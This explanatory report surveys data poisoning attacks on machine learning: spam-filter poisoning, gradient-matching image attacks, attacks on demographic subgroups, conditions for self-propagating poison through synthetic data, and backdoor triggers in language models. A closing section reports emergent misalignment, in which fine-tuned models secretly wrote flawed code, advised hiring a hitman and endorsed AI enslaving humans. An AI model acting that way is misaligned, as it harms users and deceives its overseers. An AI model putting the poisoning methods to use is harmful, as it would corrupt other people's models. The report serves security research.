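# Targeting and Spillover in Data Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Systems

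## What data poisoning is, and what it means to aim it or for it to spread

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters a machine learning system's training data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker wants. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers fed fake network traffic to a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. Later attacks were on image classifiers, and then on the large language models behind chatbots, whose makers collect much of their training text from the open web.

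A machine learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the examples. Nobody checks the resulting rules individually, which would be impossible for a large model. So whoever supplies some of the examples has some control over the rules.

Suppose a spam filter scores each word by the share of training messages containing it that were spam. The company name Northgate occurs in ten training messages, nine of them spam, so its score is 0.9 and mail that mentions Northgate tends to land in the spam folder. Someone then slips in 90 more messages that mention Northgate and are labeled "harmless". Now only nine of the 100 messages containing the name are spam, and its score drops to 0.09. Mail about Northgate gets through, although the filter's code hasn't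 changed and it still catches other spam.

SpamBayes, a real and once popular filter, works in a similar way, and in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley showed how to poison it. Their attack did the opposite of the one in the Northgate example and made the filter throw away good mail. The attacker could only send emails, all of which entered the training set labeled "spam". In the "dictionary attack", those emails contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words, so the filter learned to treat nearly every word in ordinary mail as a sign of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter became so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from using it.

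The "focused attack" has a narrower purpose, which is to make a spam filter block a particular email. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid might send the customer spam full of words the bid will probably contain, such as the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen emails. The filter misfiled the target email 32% of the time when they used 100 attack emails against an inbox of 5,000 and the attacker could guess half the words in the target.

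### What the attacker wants

The dictionary attack is an indiscriminate attack, which makes a model worse overall. NIST calls this "availability" poisoning because the victim ends up without a usable system. The focused attack is a targeted attack, which changes the model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. NIST modelled its own classification on *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. The survey adds a third type, the backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a set signal, called the trigger. In the first well-known case, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and relabelled those images as a single class. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

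Backdoors differ from other targeted attacks in that they require a change to the input after training. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) describes the usual setup, in which a targeted attack makes the model fail on one particular image that the attacker does not modify. A backdoor works on any image once somebody adds the trigger to it, so the attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later input.

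With language models, the line between backdoors and targeted poisoning gets blurry. Only the attacker will type a trigger that is a string of nonsense, but if the trigger is a politician's name, thousands of people will type it unknowingly, and the backdoor behaves like a targeted attack on a topic. NIST's examples of targeted poisoning include a model that botches its summaries whenever a query contains a certain word. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sensibly calls the backdoor a special case of targeted poisoning that is treated separately because of its trigger. The "Northgate" example could be classified as either.

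How much of the training data an attacker must control depends partly on the attack's goal. An indiscriminate attack has to shift the model's predictions on a large part of the inputs it might see, which takes a substantial change to the model. Targeted attacks need less control over the training set and are therefore easier to carry out, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out. The usual measure of that control is the poison budget, which is the share or number of training examples the attacker controls. How large the budget looks depends on the unit. The dictionary attack used only about 1% of the messages, but those messages were extremely long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that at 2% of the messages, the attack text contained between six and seven times as many words and other tokens as all the legitimate training data. For language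 models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) sets the budget as a fixed number of examples instead of a share.

The attack success rate, such as the 32% above, is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. On its own, this rate doesn't measure aim, since a filter that junks all mail would also score 100% on the rival's bid. Measuring aim also requires the model's performance on everything the attacker meant to leave alone.

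Attackers also have to get past whoever inspects the data. Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels look correct to a human checker. The Berkeley emails qualify because they were spam and were labeled as spam. In a more current example from NIST, antivirus firms and similar services accept suspicious files from anyone but assign the labels themselves, so an attacker can choose the file but not its label. An attacker planting a clean-label backdoor typically needs more poisoned examples than one who can also falsify labels.

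Narrow attacks are also harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues built a defence that tested whether each new email made the filter worse on a sample of known mail. It caught every dictionary-attack email but could not tell focused-attack emails from ordinary spam, because those emails affected how the filter would classify a message that had not arrived yet.

### Poisoning is not prompt injection

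NIST distinguishes data poisoning from prompt injection by what the attacker controls. A poisoner controls part of the training data, while a prompt injector controls input to a model that has already been trained. This input can be the user's own message (direct injection) or a web page, email or document that the system retrieves (indirect injection). Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can treat a sentence in a document as an instruction.

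The same web page can be used for prompt injection or data poisoning. In prompt injection, a chatbot opens the page and obeys a sentence hidden in it, so removing the page generally removes the problem. In poisoning, a developer's crawler collects the page and a later model trains on it. The effect is then in the model's weights and remains in every copy of the model, even after the page is gone.

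The literature uses these terms more loosely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says "poisoning" is too vague on its own, because people apply it to pre-training data, the documents a chatbot searches, an agent's stored memory and even monitoring logs. This report uses the word only for attacks on training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues also distinguish model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers directly with the model or the training program and doesn't need to alter the data.

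### Where a language model takes in data

A modern language model is trained in stages, and different people can influence the data at each one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast quantity of text, much of it from the web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far too many for anyone to read. Anyone who can publish online has a chance of getting text into this data, and an attacker may also buy lapsed web addresses that appear in a published dataset and change the content they serve. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as sample questions with exemplary answers. Employees, contractors, crowdworkers and contributors to open datasets have access at this stage. In the feedback stage, people compare the model's answers, and training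 pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, so these raters can influence it too. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is written by a model, at any of these stages. Someone who has poisoned the model that writes the data may also affect the model that learns from it.

Papers disagree somewhat about how open the later stages of training are to outsiders. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) treats them as out of reach for ordinary web users, and therefore treats pre-training as the main concern. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that organisations typically depend on crowdsourced or community-made instruction data, which they struggle to vet. Both can be right, because developers get their data from different sources. An outsider may be able to poison a popular free dataset that one company downloads, but not the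 fine-tuning data that another writes in-house.

### Three questions about aim

"Can poison be aimed?" is really three questions, and an attack can do well on one and fail the others.

Research has mostly studied which inputs a poisoning attack affects. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) formalizes this with two collections of inputs: a target distribution, where the attacker wants errors, and a clean distribution, where the model should perform as it did before. For a targeted attack, the target distribution is a short list of inputs. For a backdoor, it is every ordinary input with the trigger added, and the clean distribution is the same inputs without the trigger. An attack is well aimed if it causes many errors on the target distribution and leaves performance on the clean distribution unchanged.

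An attacker cannot always control which models train on the poison. The contractor in the spam example could, because he emailed the victim directly and the victim's filter trained on those emails. But any developer may collect a poisoned web page, filter it out or never come across it. The attacker also may not know what kind of model will train on the poison. The common workaround is to design it on a surrogate, a stand-in model of the attacker's own, and hope that it transfers to the target. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks do transfer with high probability under mild conditions. This helps an attacker who cannot inspect the target, but poison that transfers to an unseen target may also affect models the attacker never considered.

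An attacker may want to harm the models of one company or country and spare everyone else's, including their own. For an attacker who plants poison on the web, the best chance of doing this is to find text that the victim trains on and others don't. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that outsiders can get poison into web-scale training data at a practical scale, and it suggests two opportunities for attackers. In a language with little online text, a given amount of poison makes up a larger share of the total. Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools also make it easier for an attacker to plan around them, although it is still unclear how much this helps in practice. Neither opportunity lets an attacker single out one owner's models very well, because poison in a language with little online text reaches everyone who trains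 on that language, and a public dataset has many users.

### Three kinds of spillover

Spillover is any effect beyond the intended target, and it comes in three kinds that roughly mirror the questions about aim.

Poison aimed at one input can also affect other inputs to the same model, which is called collateral damage. If spam full of a rival's product names trains a filter to block the rival's bid, the filter may also block a colleague's harmless note about those products.

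A poisoning attack can also affect other models trained on the same data. The models' only connection may be a shared source, such as a website that two companies both crawl or a dataset they both download.

Poisoning can also spread from an upstream model to downstream models built from its weights or from text it generates, even if the downstream developer never handled the poisoned data. The developer might fine-tune the upstream model for a new purpose, or use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". NIST warns that a weakness in one widely used model can affect a large range of applications built on it, and notes that researchers have found backdoors that survive later fine-tuning and safety training.

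### What self-propagation would take

None of this yet makes poison behave like a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine. Poison is self-propagating if it can make new copies of itself in new systems without further work by the attacker. For poison that travels through data, three things have to happen:

1. The poisoned system produces new poison.
2. That poison enters another system's training data.
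3. Enough of it arrives to work again.

The spam filter can't write new poison, because it only sorts mail. A language model does write, and its text can end up in training data. Developers deliberately use models to generate synthetic data, and people post model output on the web, where crawlers collect it. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume in their standard picture of an AI system that developers periodically fine-tune the model on data from its own operation. Fine-tuning a poisoned model may carry a backdoor into the new one, but that alone is inheritance, because the old model has written no new poison and the backdoor reaches only the systems where developers use the weights.

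Whether the last condition is met depends on how much poison reaches the next model. A poisoned model's infection rate is the share of its synthetic data that contains the poison. If the infection rate is 2%, and synthetic text from that model makes up a tenth of the next model's training data, then 0.2% of that training data is poisoned. An attack that needs 1% would stop spreading at that point. An attack that needs a fixed number of examples could still spread, because 2% of 100,000 synthetic documents is 2,000 poisoned ones, however much clean text surrounds them. For the chain to continue, each later generation must also receive enough poison.

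Spreading can also conflict with staying hidden. A backdoor with a rare trigger stays hidden because the model behaves normally on ordinary requests. But developers mostly use ordinary requests to produce synthetic data, so on the face of it the infection rate should be close to zero. To spread, the poison would have to appear in everyday output, where people can find it, or travel in a form that readers of the text do not recognise.

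## Aiming at one picture or one group of people

The narrowest target an attacker can choose is a single input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to classify one suitcase as safe and can alter a small fraction of the training images. A person labels these images, so the alterations have to be faint. The attacker does not alter the photo of the suitcase that the trained system will classify.

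The problem has two levels, because the attacker chooses some of the data but the developer's training turns that data into weights:

minimise over P: ℓ(x, y′; w\*), where w\* = the weights w that minimise ℓ(D ∪ P; w)

P is the poison, D is the rest of the training data, x is the suitcase and y′ is the wrong label, "safe". The loss ℓ measures how far the model's answers are from the given labels. The second half of the formula describes ordinary training, and the first half describes the attacker's goal, which is for the trained model to also label the suitcase "safe".

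Nothing in the formula keeps the model's other answers the same. Those that don't change stay the same because about 99% of the training data is still clean and the model keeps learning to fit it. Researchers usually check for side effects by measuring overall accuracy, which according to Geiping and colleagues does not drop noticeably in such attacks. But this check can miss small changes. On a test set of 10,000 images, ten extra mistakes lower accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, which is easy to miss.

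### From feature collision to gradient matching

To solve the problem exactly, the attacker would have to calculate how each changed pixel affects the final weights through every step of training. This calculation is infeasible for a deep network, so practical attacks approximate it.

Feature collision, an attack from 2018, targets a single picture and ignores most of the training process. An image classifier converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer divides the space of possible features into classes. To make a network classify a photo of an otter as a dog, the attacker slightly alters photos of dogs until their features nearly match those of the otter photo. The altered photos still look like dogs and carry the label "dog". When the last layer learns to classify them as dogs, it also classifies the otter as a dog because its features are nearly the same.

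Feature collision works if the developer retrains only the last layer of an already trained network, because the features then stay fixed. If the developer trains the whole network from scratch, the features keep changing and no longer collide. Geiping and colleagues tested the attack against from-scratch training on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, and it succeeded 1.25% of the time.

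Their own method, gradient matching, succeeded 90% of the time in the same test. It exploits the way training moves the weights. At each step, the training program computes a gradient, which tells it how to change the weights to reduce the loss. If the attacker could add the otter photo with the label "dog", its gradient would pull the weights towards the wrong answer, but a human checker would catch the false label. So the attacker alters photos of real dogs until their combined gradient points the same way as the one the mislabeled otter would have produced. The measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

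cos = (g_otter · g_poison) / (‖g_otter‖ × ‖g_poison‖)

A value of 1 means the gradients point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. If the poison tilts the overall training gradient far enough towards the otter's, each small enough step the developer takes to fit the data also brings the model closer to labelling the otter "dog".

The attacker can optimise this agreement only for the weights of one existing network, and has to hope that it holds for all the weights the victim's network passes through during training. In Geiping and colleagues' measurements, it mostly did. The average agreement stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas training on clean data pushed the other way.

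The method also required little enough computation to use on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos. Poisoning 0.05% of the photos changed the target's predicted label 80% of the time on ResNet-18, with no pixel value shifted by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Computing the poison took less than four GPU hours. Geiping and colleagues estimate that the best earlier method for networks trained from scratch would have needed more than 500 GPU days.

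These budgets are larger than the percentages suggest. CIFAR-10, the standard dataset in this research, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so a 1% budget means altering 500 images to change one prediction. On ImageNet, even 0.05% is more than 500 images. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* objects to percentage budgets because the same percentage can give very different success rates on datasets of different sizes.

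### Some pictures hardly move

Success rates like 80% or 90% are averages over randomly chosen targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the results for individual targets. They used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes as each of the nine other classes, giving 900 pairs of target and wrong label. Every attack had a 1% budget and eight trials, each on a freshly initialised network. An attack counted as a success only if the network gave the exact label the attacker wanted.

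The average success rate was 78.94%, raised by the 528 of 900 pairs (58.67%) that succeeded in all eight trials. Another 157 pairs (17.44%) succeeded less than 40% of the time. These figures imply that the 372 pairs that did not always succeed averaged only about 49%.

Xu and colleagues explain that images a model classifies easily are hard to poison. If a network gets a picture right early in training and keeps getting it right whatever the random starting weights, a lot of clean data supports that answer, and a few hundred poisoned images have to outweigh all of it. A picture whose predicted label keeps changing during training is already near a boundary between classes, so the poison only has to move that boundary slightly.

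Ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA, is the share of correct answers that clean networks give for one picture over the course of training. For CIFAR-10, the answers came from 100 clean networks, each trained for 40 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and tested on the picture after every epoch, for a total of 4,000 answers. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% of the time on a second car with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% of the time on a third with an EPA of 0.0275.

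Clean networks almost never recognise that last car, so some of the success on low-EPA images may not depend on poison. In one later comparison, Xu and colleagues dropped 1,135 of 9,000 pairs because the clean model already gave the answer the attacker wanted.

Still, a larger experiment of 72,000 attack runs found a wide gap between the 50 images with the highest EPA in each class and the 50 with the lowest. Attacks on high-EPA planes succeeded 47.28% of the time, against 93.83% for low-EPA planes. A trained network's confidence would not have shown which planes were easier to attack. In one test, the network was 99.85% confident on average about a set of high-EPA planes, which attackers could get misclassified as birds 47% of the time. It was 99.99% confident about a set with lower EPA, where the attack worked 91% of the time.

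Adding more poison helps only a little with hard targets. On ten high-EPA images, increasing the budget from 1% (500 images) to 5% (2,500 images) raised the success rate from 63.8% to 72.5%. On ten low-EPA images, 50 poisoned images were enough to reach 70%.

An attack's difficulty also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants, and EPA doesn't account for this. Xu and colleagues therefore add a "poisoning distance". Starting from a clean model's weights, they compute the gradient that would move the picture towards a particular wrong label, then find the smallest single step in that direction that makes the model give that label. A shorter distance should mean an easier attack. For ships, the easiest wrong class had an average distance of 0.085 and a success rate of 93%, while the hardest had 0.119 and 67%. For horses, the measure gave the reverse order. A second measure uses an earlier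 theorem to calculate a share of poison below which training could not settle on the altered weights. It also separates easy from hard attacks fairly well, with some exceptions. All these measures need only clean models, so a defender can calculate them before any attack.

EPA separates the extremes well, but on 200 randomly chosen images its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, which explains about 2% of the variation. It also failed on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 500 training images for each. In one test, attacks succeeded 66% of the time on high-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA ones, the reverse of what EPA predicts. Xu and colleagues attribute this to undertrained networks, whose predictions fluctuate too much to be informative. That is plausible, but it is still unclear whether EPA works on datasets much bigger than CIFAR-10.

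The unevenness is a problem for an attacker with a specific purpose. Someone who only wants to embarrass a developer can choose a picture that is easy to attack. But an attacker who needs to get a particular suitcase through can't switch to an easier target, and that suitcase may be among the 17%.

### When the attacker doesn't know the network

Xu and colleagues also assumed a strong attacker, who knew the clean training data, the network's architecture (its arrangement of layers) and the training method. The attacker altered images already in the training set, which is easier than adding new ones because each alteration also removes a clean image. Even under these conditions, 17% of pairs resisted the attack.

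Gradient matching requires less information. Geiping and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its starting weights or the order in which training uses the images. The attacker also needs only the images to be poisoned, not the full dataset. Older attacks were far more sensitive to changes in conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reproduced four of them under roughly their original conditions, with success rates of 69% to 92%, then changed one condition at a time. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim randomly flipped and cropped its training images, as is routine. A backdoor attack's success rate fell from 69% on one architecture to as low as 18% on ResNet-18.

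The same benchmark includes a harder test with a 1% budget, pixel changes of at most 8 and networks trained from scratch, in which the attacker designs the poison on one architecture and victims with others train on it. Older attacks managed between 0% and 4%. Geiping and colleagues report these results for gradient matching, over 100 trials:

| Architectures used to design the poison | Success on ResNet-18 | Success on MobileNet-V2 | Success on VGG11 |
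|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 only | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Two networks of each of the three types | 49% | 38% | 35% |

Poison designed on ResNet-18 works quite well on MobileNet-V2, which is a similar network, but poorly on VGG11. An attacker who guesses the architecture wrong will therefore probably miss the target. The poor transfer also limits spillover. If one company trains a ResNet and another trains a VGG11 on the same poisoned images, the poison will usually not affect the VGG11.

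An attacker can restore the poison's effect on its target by designing it on several architectures at once, as the table's second row shows, but the poison then no longer spares bystanders. At least with these methods, an attacker who is unsure which architecture the victim uses has to choose between missing the victim and hitting other people.

Geiping and colleagues tested the case where the attacker knows nothing about the network by uploading a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model without revealing its design. They allowed much stronger pixel changes, up to 32. The wrong label was among the model's top five guesses in all five runs, but was its top guess in only one.

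### Aiming at a group

Using five hundred images to change one prediction is inefficient for an attacker who wants to change many, but less so if the predictions are for similar inputs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* introduced attacks on a group of similar inputs, such as those representing people in one demographic category. The later *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between indiscriminate and targeted poisoning because the attacker picks a region of possible inputs instead of a list of known ones. The attack should therefore also work on group members the attacker has never seen.

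In this work, a group is a set of inputs that are close to each other by some measure of distance. The attacker can define the group by known attributes, such as a given race and age band, or run a clustering algorithm on the features that a neural network has learned and pick one of the clusters. The poison is crude. The attacker takes examples that resemble the group, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training data, so the poison is not clean-label.

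To measure the result, *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* trains one model on the clean data and one on the poisoned data, and compares their error rates on test examples that neither has seen:

target damage = (poisoned model's error rate − clean model's error rate), inside the group

collateral damage = (poisoned model's error rate − clean model's error rate), outside the group

The table shows the average for the five hardest-hit clusters on each dataset when the attacker adds as many poisoned examples as the cluster has real ones.

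| Task and model | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10, VGG-16) | 61.6% | 1.3% |
| Judging gender from faces (UTKFace, VGG-16) | 38.5% | 2.9% |
| Predicting income from census data (UCI Adult, small network) | 34.3% | 1.4% |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive (IMDB, BERT) | 12.9% | 0.5% |

These attacks used little poison. On CIFAR-10, 126 mislabeled images out of about 25,000 gave one group an error rate of 74%. On the face dataset, 29 images raised one group's error rate by 50 percentage points. Gradient matching, by contrast, uses 500 images to change how a model classifies a single picture. The comparison is not quite fair, since an attacker who can falsify labels has a much easier job, but it suggests that a whole cluster is easier to attack than an isolated point inside one.

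These are the attacker's best results, because the averages cover only the groups where the attack did most harm. The low collateral damage is also weak evidence that the attack was precise, because far more inputs lie outside the group than inside it. With CIFAR-10 divided into 100 clusters, an average cluster contains about 100 of the 10,000 test images. Target damage of 61.6% is then about 62 extra errors, while collateral damage of 1.3% on the other 9,900 images is about 129. By this rough count, there were about twice as many extra errors outside the group as inside. Some of the 129 may have nothing to do with the poison, since any two training runs differ a little, and for one of the film review models the collateral damage was slightly negative.

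Groups that the attacker defines by attributes are harder to damage than groups found by a clustering algorithm. With two poisoned examples for every real one, attacks on the face classifier that retrained only its last layer caused average damage of 19.2% to the five worst-hit groups defined by race and age, and 33.5% to the five worst-hit clusters. Clusters were also better targets when they came from the network's later layers, whose features are the most useful for the task. An attacker therefore does best by targeting categories the model has already formed, but these may not match the people or things the attacker wants to harm.

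Attacks on people are still possible. In the census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On the face dataset, the easiest group to attack was Latino and Middle Eastern people in one age band, for whom accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. Accuracy for White people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The face model's only information about race and age came from the pixels, so it must have learned these distinctions by itself.

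Attacks on a group are also weaker when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. When the attacker found the clusters with a network different from the victim's, average damage to the five worst-hit CIFAR-10 groups dropped from 61.6% to 15.7%. Collateral damage stayed below about 2%.

Gradient matching also works better when its targets come from one cluster, but it is less effective against many pictures at once than against one. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* tested it on 30 targets at once, with the usual 500 poisoned images. On average, it hit 7.2% of the targets (about two of the 30) when they were random members of one class, and 13.4% (about four) when they came from the same cluster.

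### Which groups are easy to hit

*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive article from the University of Virginia, examines why some groups are much more vulnerable than others. It uses a linear support vector machine, a simple model that separates two classes with a straight boundary, and measures how many poisoned examples are needed to make the model misclassify at least half of a group.

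The same census data supplied 4,338 groups of people who earn $50,000 or less, each defined by up to three attributes such as job, education and marital status. The clean model already got 1,602 of these groups wrong by that standard, which left 2,736 to attack. The number of poisoned examples needed varied widely. The clean model classified two groups perfectly, people who had never married and divorced craft and repair workers, but a successful attack took 1,490 poisoned examples for the first group and 281 for the second.

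In two-dimensional toy data, a group at the edge of its class is easy to attack because a small shift in the boundary is enough to misclassify it. A group in the middle has neighbours of the same class on every side, so a straight boundary can't reach it without also misclassifying many of them. Those neighbours are in the training data and counteract the poison's effect on the boundary. Attacking one such group required more than 800 poisoned examples.

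Collateral damage is thus partly a problem for the attacker too. The article measures it as the difference in loss on the clean training data between the original model and the model the attacker wants, which strongly correlates with the amount of poison needed. On the toy data, group size had no clear correlation with that amount. Groups that share their attributes with many high earners were often easier to get misclassified, since the data on those high earners already moves the model towards the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues' stable planes are consistent with this explanation, as they seem to have plenty of clean data supporting their correct label.

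A straight boundary is a very limited model, so this result doesn't establish that only precise attacks can work with little poison. A deep network can bend its boundary around a small group in the middle of a class, and in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* the larger networks were generally easier to attack than the smaller ones. Much remains unexplained even for the linear model, where two groups of similar size needed very different amounts of poison although they differed only in "relationship status" and the clean model classified them equally well.

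### Why no algorithm can protect every small group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* also proves that defence is impossible for a certain kind of learner. Suppose n training examples are divided into k separate groups, and the learner assigns each group's label using only the examples in that group. The smallest group has at most n/k examples. If the attacker adds the same number of similar examples with the opposite label, nothing in the data shows which set is genuine, so the learner can do no better than guess. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 groups, 50 poisoned examples are enough to do this to the smallest group.

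When data is more varied, its smallest groups are smaller, and an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples to target one. A defender could discard every small cluster that differs from the data around it, but this would also remove genuine data from minorities who differ from the majority.

The paper acknowledges that the proof has limits. Real networks do not treat each group in isolation, and in the experiments no group fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as much poison as real data. The proof also covers only algorithms that have no information beyond the training data. A developer who keeps a trusted, carefully labeled test set with enough members of each group can see that something has gone wrong. Building such a set takes work, and the developer has to guess beforehand which groups someone might attack. Automatic filters that look for outliers gave inconsistent protection in the same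 experiments and sometimes made the damage worse.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, ask more generally how well the best possible learning algorithm could protect a single prediction. Their adversary sees the entire training set and the test example, and can then change a share η of the training examples. The level of protection depends on η and on d, the "VC dimension", which measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of inputs to which those rules can assign labels in every possible combination.

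Hanneke and colleagues showed in 2022 that if one of the rules is always right, the best achievable error is proportional to d × η. Chornomaz and colleagues settle the more realistic case, in which even the best rule makes some mistakes. The adversary can then force extra errors at a rate of about √(d × η), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and a budget η of 0.1%, d × η is 1%, but its square root is 10%. Reducing the amount of poison also helps less in this case, because cutting it to a hundredth only cuts the extra errors to about a tenth.

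The square root comes from an argument about coin tosses. A learner sees many tosses of a biased coin and must guess one more. The adversary knows the result of that last toss and can change 1% of the tosses the learner sees. Any decent learner will mostly guess heads if the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and mostly tails if it lands heads 40% of the time. Its chance of guessing heads must therefore climb from low to high between 40% and 60%. If we divide that range into ten steps of two percentage points, at least one step must account for about a tenth of the climb. The adversary picks a coin in the middle of that step. If the hidden toss is heads, the adversary makes the series look one point more like tails, and vice versa. This lowers the learner's chance of guessing correctly by roughly ten percentage points, and 10% is the square root of 1%.

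With d coins instead of one, each coin accounts for about 1/d of the data, and the adversary can use the whole budget on the coin it is targeting. If there are ten coins, a budget of 0.1% of the data is about 1% of that coin's tosses, which is why d multiplies η. An attack on a small group concentrates the budget in the same way.

The learner also has to use some randomness. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an adversary can drive any deterministic learner's error close to 100% with a budget of around 1/√n. Suppose, for example, that a learner predicts whichever side of a fair coin came up more often. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads usually falls within 100 of 5,000, so an adversary who can change 100 tosses (1%) can nearly always tip the majority to the wrong side. A learner that guesses at random, with odds that shift gradually as the count changes, has no such tipping point. Chornomaz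 and colleagues showed that randomness can still protect the learner even if the adversary sees its random numbers in advance.

More data does not help if the attacker's share stays the same, because the formula does not depend on the dataset's size. It does help if the attacker can only supply a fixed number of examples. For modern image networks, the formula gives no useful guarantee. With a 1% budget, √(d × η) reaches 100% at d = 100, and a network with millions of weights is far more flexible than that. Many clean pictures supporting the right answer, rather than a theorem, protected the planes that withstood Xu and colleagues' attacks.

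## Insecure code that changed a model's unrelated answers

A poisoned image classifier can only give wrong labels, and in the attacks on groups, its error rate outside the target group barely rose. A language model responds to many kinds of requests, so poison meant to teach it one bad behavior can spill over in many more ways. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case, and its first results appeared as a preprint in February 2025.

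Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help without mentioning security, and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as expected, but its answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. When a user was bored, it suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that would cause wooziness. When a user was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. It also said that AI should enslave humans.

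Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A model is "misaligned" when its behaviour conflicts with human values or its developer's intentions, and "emergent" refers to the effect appearing mainly in larger models. To measure it, they asked each model eight open-ended questions many times and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100. According to the paper's supplement, they counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned and excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the questions include what the model would do as ruler of the world.

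### What the controls rule out

One control used the same kind of training with secure code. Those models did not become hostile, so neither fine-tuning itself nor training on bare code explains the effect.

A second possibility is that the fine-tuning simply weakened the model's safety training. To test this, Betley and colleagues compared their models with "jailbroken" ones, fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The jailbroken models complied but didn't show the same hostility on innocent questions. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. The effect also appeared in a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that had no safety training.

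The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the user's request to ask for it explicitly, for example to teach a class. This largely prevented the broad change. Because the assistant's answers were identical in both datasets, flawed code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the broad change depends on the intent the examples imply, which is to help a teacher in the control and to secretly sabotage a customer in the original dataset.

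Later work found that this control did not remove the effect completely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same data, then added similar classroom wording to the eight questions. The models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the wording and almost never without it. For models trained on secure code, the rate was near zero in both cases. With GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so a legitimate reason suppresses most of the effect, but in at least one model some of it remained hidden until the questions included classroom wording.

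### A trigger limits when, not what

Betley and colleagues also produced models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. By the measure used for backdoors, this attack is well targeted, because the models answer ordinary inputs normally. But the trigger only controls when the change appears and does not limit it to insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues make this point about their own models, which gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views across unrelated topics when a trigger was present.

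Triggers also arose without anyone planting them. In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompt said the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Diluting the insecure code with harmless chat data had a similar result, mostly confining the misalignment to prompts that the usual tests don't cover. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

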